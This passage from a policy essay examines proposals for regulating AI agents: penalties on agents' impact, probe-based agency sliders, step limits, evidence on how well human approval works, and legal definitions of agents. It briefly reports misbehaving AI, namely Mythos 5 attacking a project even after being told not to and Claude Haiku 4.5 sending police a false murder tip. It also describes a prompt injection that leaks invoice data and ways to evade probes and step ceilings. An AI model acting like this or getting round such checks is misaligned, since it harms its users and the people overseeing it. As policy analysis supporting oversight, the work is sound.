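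A careful developer could raise λ until the agent was barely useful and then lower it slightly. Turner recommends something similar, with as large a penalty as the job allows. A regulator would have to decide how much usefulness the job requires, and the developer would always have a reason to ask for more. The regulator would also have to approve the list of other goals and check the Q values, which for a real agent are rough estimates from other software. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an agent halfway through a job. The method could make agents safer if developers want it to work, but those who don't could technically comply by choosing a small λ and convenient goals.

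### A ceiling on agency

The most direct proposal is to find agency inside the model and turn it down. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest this as a way to reduce the risks that led Bengio to Scientist AI while keeping some of the benefits of agents. They divide agency into three dimensions, which they chose because these appear most often in the literature:

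- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

They want to measure each with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. To make a probe for independence, a developer would run the model through scenarios where it acts alone and others where it asks first, then find weights that give the two different scores.

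The same technique gives a way to change the trait. A second probe supplies a direction v, and software adds a multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

With only two activations, h might be (3, 1) and v might be (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the sum of the products, it starts at 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Setting α to −2 changes h to (1.8, −0.6) and lowers the score to 0.6. In the full proposal, a controller keeps adjusting α until the measured score matches a setting between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these settings agency sliders. They borrowed the idea from a dashboard that let users see and change a chatbot's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and social class.

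Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and let insurers charge more for agents with high scores. An agent in critical infrastructure, for instance, might need low independence but high persistence. Boddy and Joseph also propose hard ceilings, like emission standards, above which further development or deployment would be illegal.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs testing. They trained no probes, built no sliders and suggested no number for the ceiling. The approach would be valuable if it worked, because an agent that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested might still show its agency in its activations.

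### Whether the sliders would work

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested a method similar to the sliders on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. Yap made steering directions for five traits and ran the model on 50 simulated tasks under 36 conditions. The autonomy direction worked well at a multiplier of 2, where the model's questions to the user fell from 1.04 per task to 0.12 and its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At multipliers above 5, the model stopped making tool calls.

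The other directions worked less well. No setting of the persistence direction had a statistically significant effect. Adding the deference direction at medium strength made the model ask the user less often and act alone more, the opposite of what its label suggests. Yap concludes that all five directions mostly changed one general tendency to act alone. A developer might therefore be unable to give the infrastructure agent low independence and high persistence at the same time.

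The most serious problem for a legal ceiling is that a probe may measure a trait accurately without providing a way to control it. Yap's probes for eagerness to use tools and for attitude to risk each explained about 79% of the variation in the trait they measured. Adding the tool direction increased tool use, but adding the risk direction only made the model do less of everything. In the two-number example, subtracting v lowers the score whether or not the model's behaviour changes. A company could therefore bring an agent's score under the ceiling and sell the agent with its behaviour unchanged.

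Yap's experiment covers only one model and measures persistence crudely, by the number of turns in tasks that allowed at most five. The multipliers Yap lists are also all positive, whereas a ceiling would require turning agency down. But others have had similar trouble. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in an older Llama model. Adding a direction works on average, but the effect varies from one prompt to another, and earlier studies that Braun reviews found prompts where it backfired. Working on average is not enough when the danger lies in a few bad runs. Braun argues that the effect is unreliable because a single straight direction often doesn't match the way the model represents a behaviour. Arghal and colleagues found signs of this in their grid worlds, where a linear probe reconstructed 39% of the squares correctly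 and a more flexible one 76%. Changing the activations in a single layer of their model had no effect on its moves.

Probes have worked better when they only had to detect something. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google now uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best are about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the probes still often get through. An agent that has worked for hours has a very long record, so a probe for agency would have to handle long texts, where probes have been weakest.

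Comparing different companies' models would be harder still. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a paper on probes in deployment, describes the usual practice as training a separate probe for each model, task and level of numerical precision. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a probe that uses the activations' similarity to a set of reference examples. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 63 on another set. The new kind scored 75, and about 70 when the model was changed as well. A score of 70 means that, given one positive and one negative case, the probe ranks them correctly seven times in ten. That may be useful for monitoring, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding which of two companies has broken the law.

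Even a perfect slider would control only the model. If the ceiling makes a model stop and ask for permission, a customer can write a scaffold that replies "yes, go ahead" every time. A scaffold can also supply the persistence, as Cai and colleagues showed, so someone could build system B from a model safely under the limit. Anyone with a copy of the model could also remove the slider, as with LawZero's guardrail. A developer who wants an agent to ask before acting can ensure this more reliably by making the scaffold refuse to run a command until a person approves it. An inspector can check this safeguard by trying to run a command without approval.

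## Limiting how many steps a system may take alone

A law could require such stops for approval. Osogami, the IBM researcher who objects to training compute as a measure of danger, would limit how many actions an AI agent may take in a row before it has to consult a person. The limit would apply regardless of how the developer built the agent or how much the agent computes between actions. A cooperative developer can count actions fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that a given limit is safe or to make sure that the person consulted is paying attention.

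### The rule in order

Osogami regulates actions because an agent can affect the world only through them. Methods such as attainable utility preservation need an estimate of the state of the world. Nobody can make a good one for an agent on the open internet, or say in advance which signs would point to a coming catastrophe. A record of the agent's actions is easier to get. The rule has five steps:

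1. The developer lists every kind of action the agent may take alone, such as searching the web or calling a particular outside service.
2. The developer removes any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
3. The agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, whatever the state of the world when they start.
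4. An agent that needs more than T actions has to consult a person, and may continue only under that person's careful supervision.
5. If sequences of T actions cause no trouble over a period of use, they count as very low risk too, and the limit can rise.

Step 3 uses the same reasoning as a compute limit, which is that if models trained with 10^24 FLOP have proved harmless, a somewhat larger one is probably acceptable. Longer sequences can reach more outcomes, including bad ones, though Osogami doesn't claim that every long sequence is more dangerous than every short one. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project is consistent with this, since it consisted of things programmers do every day, such as opening accounts and submitting code.

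Developers would submit the list of actions, the limit, an explanation of how actions count toward it, and their evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether they may deploy the agent. The limit could differ between an agent that operates machinery and one that makes pictures. Osogami suggests that agents count their own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers who cheat. Some of the software for this exists. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGen, a free framework for building agents. AutoGen has a setting for how many replies an agent may make before it stops, though anyone with the code can change the number.

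Osogami accepts that collecting the evidence would slow the growth of autonomy, and writes, "This is our intention." The滞 delay depends on how much the limit rises each time. In his simplest version, it rises by one action. If each increase took a month of observation, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 82 years. With increases of 10% it would take about four years, and with tenfold increases, like the one in his example for compute, two months. He leaves the size of the increases to governments, so the same rule could be a near-permanent ban or almost no restriction.

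### What the evidence could cover

Step 3 refers to *all* sequences of T − 1 actions. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20^10, or about 10^13, possible sequences of ten steps. A company with records of a billion different ten-step runs would have seen one in ten thousand of the possible sequences. For 20 steps, there are about 10^26 sequences. These figures are too low, because "send an email" is a different action for every text and recipient.

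A developer could reply that agents don't choose actions at random, so the sequences they do produce matter most. If n runs contain no disaster, the rate of disasters is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a billion harmless runs would put it below three in a billion. That is good evidence about similar runs, but a new model or a malicious customer would produce different ones, and Osogami wants a limit that holds however the agent was built. A bound of three in a billion also gives little reassurance if the disaster is human extinction and agents make billions of runs.

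The move from T − 1 to T depends on Osogami's assumption that a permitted sequence of T − 1 actions leaves the world in a state from which any one further permitted action is safe. He says this needs empirical checking, but a record of harmless runs doesn't show how close they came to harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient. Nothing leaves the company until that last step, so a record that stopped one action earlier would look safe.

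The range of actions a system can take matters as much as the number it takes. System C, the invoice script, may send 400 invoices in a night, which a single limit for all software would probably forbid. But C can do only one thing, so there is only one possible sequence of each length, and last month's run is excellent evidence about this month's. Osogami's rule is for AI agents and wouldn't cover C, but the system might count as an agent if the company let a model choose between two fixed reminder letters for each late payer. It would then take hundreds of steps and have hardly any way to do harm. A regulator could give it a high limit, but would have to base that limit on the short list of actions, because the T − 1 formula doesn't account for how many actions are available.

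A low limit also does not prevent harm that takes only a few steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false murder tip by filling in and submitting one form. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible catastrophe, and it is reasonable to think those would take more steps.

### What counts as one step

Osogami would let developers count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to an outside service, and leave out those with little effect on it, such as generating a token. But a developer can also lower the count by making each action bigger. A task of 1,000 calls counts as 1,000 steps if the agent makes them one by one, but as ten if each tool bundles 100 of them.

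Developers already bundle calls to save time and money. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* uses the example of finding out which employees have overspent their travel budgets. An agent that makes one call at a time needs 20 calls to look up the expenses of 20 people. With Anthropic's newer method, the model writes a short program that makes all the calls and returns only the names of those who overspent. The savings come from not having to run the model again after every call.

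A regulator could require a count of the calls inside the program, which would work in this example because each call still passes through the customer's own software. It wouldn't work for a program that changes files directly on the agent's computer, where one command can delete a single file or ten thousand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a person who approves it has authorised whatever code the script contains.

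The coding agent, system B, has this problem at step 1 of the rule. If its list of actions includes "run a command", the list covers nearly everything a computer can do. Osogami says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can check them individually. Taken literally, this rules out B and most coding agents on sale, whatever their step limit. The developer could replace the open command with narrower ones such as "edit a file in this folder" and "run the tests". But running the tests means running code that B has just written, so B could still do almost anything unless the developer also confined the tests to an isolated computer.

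### Whether approval is supervision

If a person's approval restarts the count, an agent with a limit of ten calls could finish a 1,000-call job with about 100 approvals. Protection against a long, harmful sequence of calls would then depend on the people giving those approvals.

In practice, users give most approvals almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With a limit of ten calls between approvals, the 1,000-call job would reach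 its fiftieth request halfway through.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People judge requests better when they can see how each one relates to what came before. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information each group received.

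| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

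The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall improvement is large and supports Osogami's view that someone has to judge the sequence of actions, not just the next one. Still, people using the best display let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in tasks of at most 12 steps. The study doesn't show how well people would do with a log of 100 steps.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence for having people approve every action. In the study, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions than people who had set standing rules in advance. They also did slightly better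 than an automated reviewer, though that difference may be due to chance. The standing rules did badly mainly because participants usually chose "ask me" as the rule and then said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under those rules.

Yan's result and Anthropic's are compatible, because 18 requests is far fewer than 50. A person can probably supervise an agent that asks a few times a day, but people who get hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them or turn them off. In 80 of the 290 user reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing because of time pressure and fatigue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people, found that users often don't notice when their oversight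 lapses, so asking reviewers whether they were paying attention would be a poor way to enforce the rule.

Experienced users often supervise agents without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who restricted agents beforehand, planned the work with them, watched them live and reviewed the results afterwards. Anthropic concludes that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells these agents, but its data do suggest this. Watching live also has limits.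 Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

Osogami's rule is less demanding than requiring approval for every action, and a fairly high limit might improve supervision. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it shows them. People seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. With a limit of 100, the 1,000-call job would stop about ten times, though each time the reviewer would have 100 actions to understand. Osogami doesn't specify what the reviewer should see or how a regulator would know that the review was real. A regulator could require companies to insert fake dangerous requests and report how many their reviewers catch, much as airports test luggage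 screeners.

### Groups of agents

A separate limit for each agent would be easy to get around. If system E has a 1,000-call job and each agent may take ten steps, the planner can divide the work among 100 agents. Osogami proposes counting the group's actions together in an action graph, a diagram of every action and the later actions that use its results. A group may take N actions once all graphs with N − 1 actions have shown very low risk.

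This works best if one company runs E and a central controller assigns all the work, because the controller can count the actions. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that combine by accident, as when one company's agent posts a file and another's finds and uses it. A regulator would also have to decide where one run ends and the next begins, as it would for a limit on inference compute.

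Evidence is even scarcer for groups. Ten actions in a fixed order have 45 pairs in which the earlier action might feed the later one, so there are 2^45, or about 3.5 × 10^13, possible patterns of links. Combining these with the 10^13 sequences gives roughly 10^26 graphs of only ten actions.

### Scales of autonomy

Osogami reduces autonomy to one number, but engineers have long used levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels carmakers use for automated driving. Recent scales for AI agents measure different things.

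*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, a scale that the 2025 agent index used. The user directs the work at L1, shares it with the agent at L2, and advises the agent on preferences at L3. At L4, the agent needs the user only to approve risky actions or to get past an obstacle. At L5, the user only observes, with an off switch. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design decision, so a very capable agent can be at L1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions.

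Under one proposal, an independent body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it does well enough, it is rated L5, the highest level. If not, the tester gives a little more help in each round until it succeeds. An agent that always waits for permission would stall in the first round and be rated below L5, as it should. But if an agent asks for help only when it gets stuck, a better model will raise its level with no change in the design, so the test partly measures ability. A new tool would also invalidate the certificate, which is a heavy burden for products that change every few weeks.

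The levels have two weaknesses as a basis for law. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent can be about as risky as an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval, and the evidence on approvals makes this a serious concern. They also define a "user" as whoever gives the agent its task, which may be another AI agent. The workers in system E could therefore be at L2, in constant contact with their "user", with no human involved.

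Cihon and colleagues assess an agent by reading its code instead of running it, which costs less and avoids the risk of harm during the test. They grade five things as low, middle or high: the actions available, how far the environment confines the agent, how freely agents call one another, how often agents consult a person, and how well people can see what the agents are doing. A single line of code often determines the grade. In AutoGen, for example, the human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

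Three of the researchers graded ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest grade for actions, usually because they could run any code, and seven never consulted the user in at least their main work. The graders' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement on actions was 0.30 because developers add their own tools, sometimes from other frameworks. This is a problem for Osogami's rule, which starts with a list of permitted actions. If three specialists with the code in front of them can't agree on a rough grade for what an agent can do, a regulator would have trouble checking a complete list.

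Mitchell, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, and three colleagues define five levels of AI system by how much of the program the model controls (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*). At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, in order, the model chooses between two branches of the program, chooses a tool and its inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, the fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it.

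The table places some ordinary 2026 products on the three scales. The user-role levels for research mode and Comet come from the 2025 index, and the other entries follow from the published descriptions.

| Product | User's role (Feng) | Actions and consultation (Cihon) | What the model controls (Mitchell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | L1 | Conversation only; waits for the user | Its own text |
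| "Deep research" mode | L3 to L5 | Mostly fixed tools; seldom asks | Which steps to take and when to stop |
| Comet browser | L4 to L5 | Browser actions; seldom asks | Which steps to take and when to stop |
| Claude Code with every action approved | L1 to L4 | Any code; always asks | New code: fully autonomous |
| Claude Code in auto mode | L4 | Any code; asks mainly when blocked | New code: fully autonomous |

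Claude Code with approvals is hard to place on Feng's scale because it plans the whole job, like an L4 agent, but waits for permission before each action, like an L1 agent. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode an automated check reviews each action, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The usual setting has therefore moved away from the kind of human consultation that Osogami wants to require.

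The phrase "fully autonomous" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents*, a review from September 2026, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, any coding agent that runs the code it writes is fully autonomous, so millions of people could be using one. Mitchell and colleagues' text is slightly narrower than their table, because it refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent confined to an isolated computer.

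### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build fully autonomous agents. They considered how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, would fare as people gave a model more control. Some benefits grew, such as convenience, but so did most of the risks. For security, the most important step is letting an agent write its own code. At lower levels, the developer decides which code the agent can run and can block dangerous uses in advance, but an agent that writes its own code can create a security hole that nobody foresaw.

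"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers the objection that artificial general intelligence, which could help with problems such as climate change, might require full autonomy. It answers that people should keep some control over such a system too, and it finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. The claim about benefits was easier to defend in February 2025, when the paper appeared, than it is now. Anthropic reports that developers at its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest developers choose it. The paper's comparison of values at different levels of autonomy is also a matter of judgement and doesn't measure how fast risk rises from one level to the next.

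Their most vivid example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and found the mistake. By contrast, someone who approves an agent's next command usually has only a few seconds and no information beyond what the agent's own software displays.

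## How laws and official guidance define agents

Researchers proposed the limits on steps and autonomy. Governments and regulators have written their own descriptions of agents, mostly as advice to companies or as part of rules for AI in general. Much of the wording works well for that purpose, but copying it into a ban would produce a rule that either covers invoice software or leaves out coding agents, depending on the text.

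### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft technical standards that accompany the Act don't use the word as a category either. The Act regulates "AI systems". Article 3 defines these as machine-based systems that have "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

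The definition excludes systems mainly through the word "infers". The invoice script, system C, falls outside the Act because it follows fixed instructions and infers nothing. The other four test systems are covered. "Varying levels of autonomy" excludes very little, because a system with hardly any autonomy still has a level of it. The breadth is deliberate. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe the definition as "accommodating a wide range of AI systems".

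The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also gives a working description of an agent as something that takes in and processes input from its environment, then acts on that input in ways that may affect the environment, for example by calling a function. That description alone would cover a thermostat. The Commission adds that an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, and that it can't be more precise because people use the term for different things.

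Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. That seems unlikely for an agent built on a language model, since such a model plainly infers its outputs. The bigger limitation is that the definition does not distinguish system B, the coding agent, from system A, the chatbot.

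The Act can do this because its strictest requirements apply to systems with high-risk uses, and some of its outright bans cover practices such as harmful manipulation, whether or not an agent is involved. Autonomy matters mainly when the Commission decides whether to designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The model's autonomy and use of tools can settle that decision. The Commission judges the degree of autonomy and tells the company the result, so the company doesn't have to find a cutoff in the text.

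### One agent or several

Data protection regulators have written much of the European guidance, and they disagree about whether a single agent counts as agentic AI. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French regulator, CNIL, compares their wording. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, uses "AI agent" for a single system that performs certain tasks autonomously and "agentic AI" for the coordination of several agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* makes the same distinction and adds that agentic AI pursues complex goals over longer periods.

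The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses the same two terms differently. It defines an "agent" as software that can "carry out processes or tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which covers a washing machine's controller as well as B. It defines "agentic AI" much more narrowly, as a language model or similar model integrated with other tools. B is therefore agentic AI under the ICO's definition but only an AI agent under the EDPS's.

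Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, takes a third approach in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), defining an agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". The definition doesn't require the system to act on anything, so it covers a chatbot that translates a letter. It excludes any program without a language model, even one that has learned by trial and error to trade shares.

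These differences do little harm at present, because data protection law applies to personal data whatever a regulator calls the software that handles it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common products. The framework doesn't define agentic AI, as Osmond and Jego point out in *Mind the Gap* (2026). Its general definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and the framework describes arrangements between people and AI that range from fully manual to fully autonomous.

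### Singapore's two scales

Singapore's guidance is more useful because it doesn't rely on the definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026, says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". It says agents usually have some degree of independent planning and action over multiple steps, and it asks companies to assess two things separately.

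The first is the action-space, or what the agent can do. An agent may be confined to an isolated test environment, have access to the company's own systems, or reach outside services. It may be able only to read data, or also to change it. An agent that operates a whole computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do with them.

The second is autonomy, which depends partly on the agent's instructions. An agent that follows a detailed procedure decides less than one told to use its own judgment. Autonomy also depends on human involvement, which IMDA divides into four levels adapted from Feng and colleagues' user-role scale.

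An invoice system whose model chooses between two reminder letters was a difficult case for Osogami's step limit. Measured on two separate scales, the system has a lot of autonomy but a tiny action-space, so a company could sensibly let it run. The same autonomy would be much riskier for B, whose action-space includes any command.

Singapore updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version added case studies and advice on groups of agents, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. The framework does not set a score above which companies are barred from deploying an agent.

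### China's implementation opinions

China and Singapore both have formal frameworks for agentic AI, although Raji and Bashir describe Singapore's as apparently the only one. Three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued China's in May 2026. It defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's report *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

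The definition doesn't specify whether a system needs all five abilities. If it needs all five, a developer could take its agent outside the definition by removing the memory. If one is enough, a security camera that detects movement might qualify. DigiChina's *Lexicon* also found that official and academic texts use several Chinese terms for an agent, including one that means "intelligent entity" and another that means "intelligent agent".

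The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows that a company would need to know which sector its agent serves much more than whether the agent meets the definition. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies mostly on companies assessing themselves. It also calls for a distinction between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone, but it doesn't specify which decisions belong in which group.

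### The E-SIGN Act

The US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN Act) of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records, wholly or partly without review by a person at the time. The definition doesn't require a goal, a plan or any AI, so a program that confirms orders for an online bookshop qualifies.

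Congress had a good reason to make the definition so broad. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract binds. The broad definition helps both the bookshop and its customers, because they want their contracts to be enforceable.

Applying the E-SIGN definition and the EDPS's definition of agentic AI to the test systems gives very different results.

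| System | "Electronic agent" under E-SIGN | "Agentic AI" for the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| B: coding agent | Yes, because it runs commands that nobody reviews first | No, because it is a single agent |
| C: invoice script | Yes, because it sends invoices without review | No, because it coordinates no agents |
| E: group of agents | Yes, because its members act without review | Yes, because one agent coordinates the others |

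A ban based on the E-SIGN wording would outlaw C and most online shops, while one based on the EDPS wording would leave B legal even if B could do everything E does.

A system can also easily cross the boundary between B and E. If B starts a copy of itself to search some files while it edits others, it becomes agentic AI under the EDPS wording until the copy finishes. E's developer could avoid that wording by having one agent plan, do and check the work in turn.

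### Osmond and Jego's survey

Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts with developers' own descriptions of how agents work. The texts included the EU AI Act; documents from the EDPS, the ICO and NIST; a 2025 European Commission report on agentic AI; the OECD and G7 principles; and guidance from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales. They also included two that are hardly regulatory instruments, an academic working paper on AI that obeys treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. For Singapore, Osmond and Jego used the general AI framework of 2020 and concluded that it doesn't define agentic AI, although the new framework had come out about two months before their paper.

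They found four recurring errors:

- *Human qualities.* Many texts describe agents as reasoning, deciding or making judgments. Osmond and Jego think this draws regulators' attention to the model's supposed judgment and away from the permissions its developer gave it.
- *Counting agents.* The EDPS and the Commission's report treat agentic AI as a group of agents, although a single model with tools and a loop can do a lot of damage.
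- *Levels of autonomy.* The EU AI Act, NIST and others treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego say the change from a chatbot to an agent is structural.
- *Learning and memory.* The New South Wales guidance says agents learn continuously. In most deployed agents, the model's settings don't change, and the "memory" is earlier text that the scaffold puts back into the prompt.

The criticism about counting agents is the strongest, as systems B and E show. The criticism about memory is technically correct, but Osmond and Jego draw too much from it. They say a regulator might require a new assessment because an agent has supposedly evolved, when "the system has not changed at all". But the shop owner's program would choose different actions as its file of results grew, even if its model never changed, so a regulator could reasonably want to test it again.

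They are right that an inspector can check permissions more easily than judgment. But they also say that the developer's instructions and the tool permissions strictly limit what an agent does. Tool permissions can do this, but instructions are less reliable. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked even after researchers had told it not to.

#### Whether agency is structural

Osmond and Jego use "structural change" to mean adding a scaffold's loop and tools to a model. An inspector could check the code for this loop and could usually tell whether it was there.

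The loop is a good way to explain what an agent is, but even a simple chatbot can have one. Darous notes that ChatGPT could already browse the web in March 2023. A chatbot that looks up the weather, finds that it has the wrong town and searches again has both a loop and a tool. B differs from this chatbot in how many steps it takes, what its tools can change and how often a person intervenes, all of which are matters of degree. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. A regulator could use the loop to decide which systems to examine, but would need another criterion to decide which to forbid.

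#### The supposed gap at Level 3

Osmond and Jego claim in their survey that regulators define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems and so create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents. By Level 3, they mean a system in which one model plans and carries out several steps but keeps nothing afterwards. None of the definitions they quote mentions Level 4 or 5. The claim also relies on levels, an approach they elsewhere call a fallacy.

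The EDPS and the Commission's report both use "agentic AI" in a sense that excludes single agents. This doesn't exempt single agents from any legal duty, because neither text is binding and the AI Act covers single agents as AI systems. But if a lawmaker banned "agentic AI" using either definition, the ban would not cover single agents.

### Testing and buying agents

Vague definitions can cause trouble even without a ban. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines how they could affect military testing and purchasing. CSIS compared leading companies' definitions of an agent and found that they agreed only on the need for autonomy. They differed on whether an agent also needs a language model, memory or the ability to learn, and on what autonomy involves. For example, IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while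 the consultancy McKinsey calls a chatbot that writes sonnets a rudimentary agent.

If "agent" can mean either a fixed script or a system that makes decisions on its own, testers can't write one standard test for agents. A test suited to the script would be far too easy for the autonomous system.

Buyers have a similar problem. If a defence ministry asks suppliers for "agentic capabilities" and specifies nothing else, one could deliver a chatbot and another a system with more freedom than the ministry realised, and both would have met the contract. CSIS notes that suppliers have reason to call simple automation an agent, which makes it sound more impressive, and to call a powerful agent an assistant, which helps it avoid scrutiny. A ban on agentic AI would give companies a strong reason to call their agents assistants.

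CSIS relies on hypothetical cases instead of actual purchases that went wrong, so it doesn't establish how often they do. Still, it sensibly proposes that suppliers fill in a sheet for each system, stating what it can start alone, what needs approval, where it fits into the organisation's work and who is responsible when it acts. Testers would then choose tests to match, with the hardest for systems that have a lot of autonomy and access to critical equipment.

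This approach also deals with the obedient user of system D, the question-answering model. CSIS treats agency as arising from the software together with the people and rules around it. If officers always accept a planning tool's suggestions, an assessment of the whole arrangement would find that the tool in effect makes the decisions. The ministry can do this assessment because it knows where it will use the tool, but a developer that needs to know whether it may build a model can't assess how every future customer will use it.

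### Why a ban needs different wording

A definition that works well for guidance can work badly for a ban because mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a definition classifies 95 of 100 products correctly. Under guidance, the makers of the other five might keep unnecessary records or miss useful advice. Under a ban, they might have to withdraw a harmless product or could legally keep selling a dangerous one. A ban would probably also raise the error rate, because companies would redesign dangerous products to fall outside the definition.

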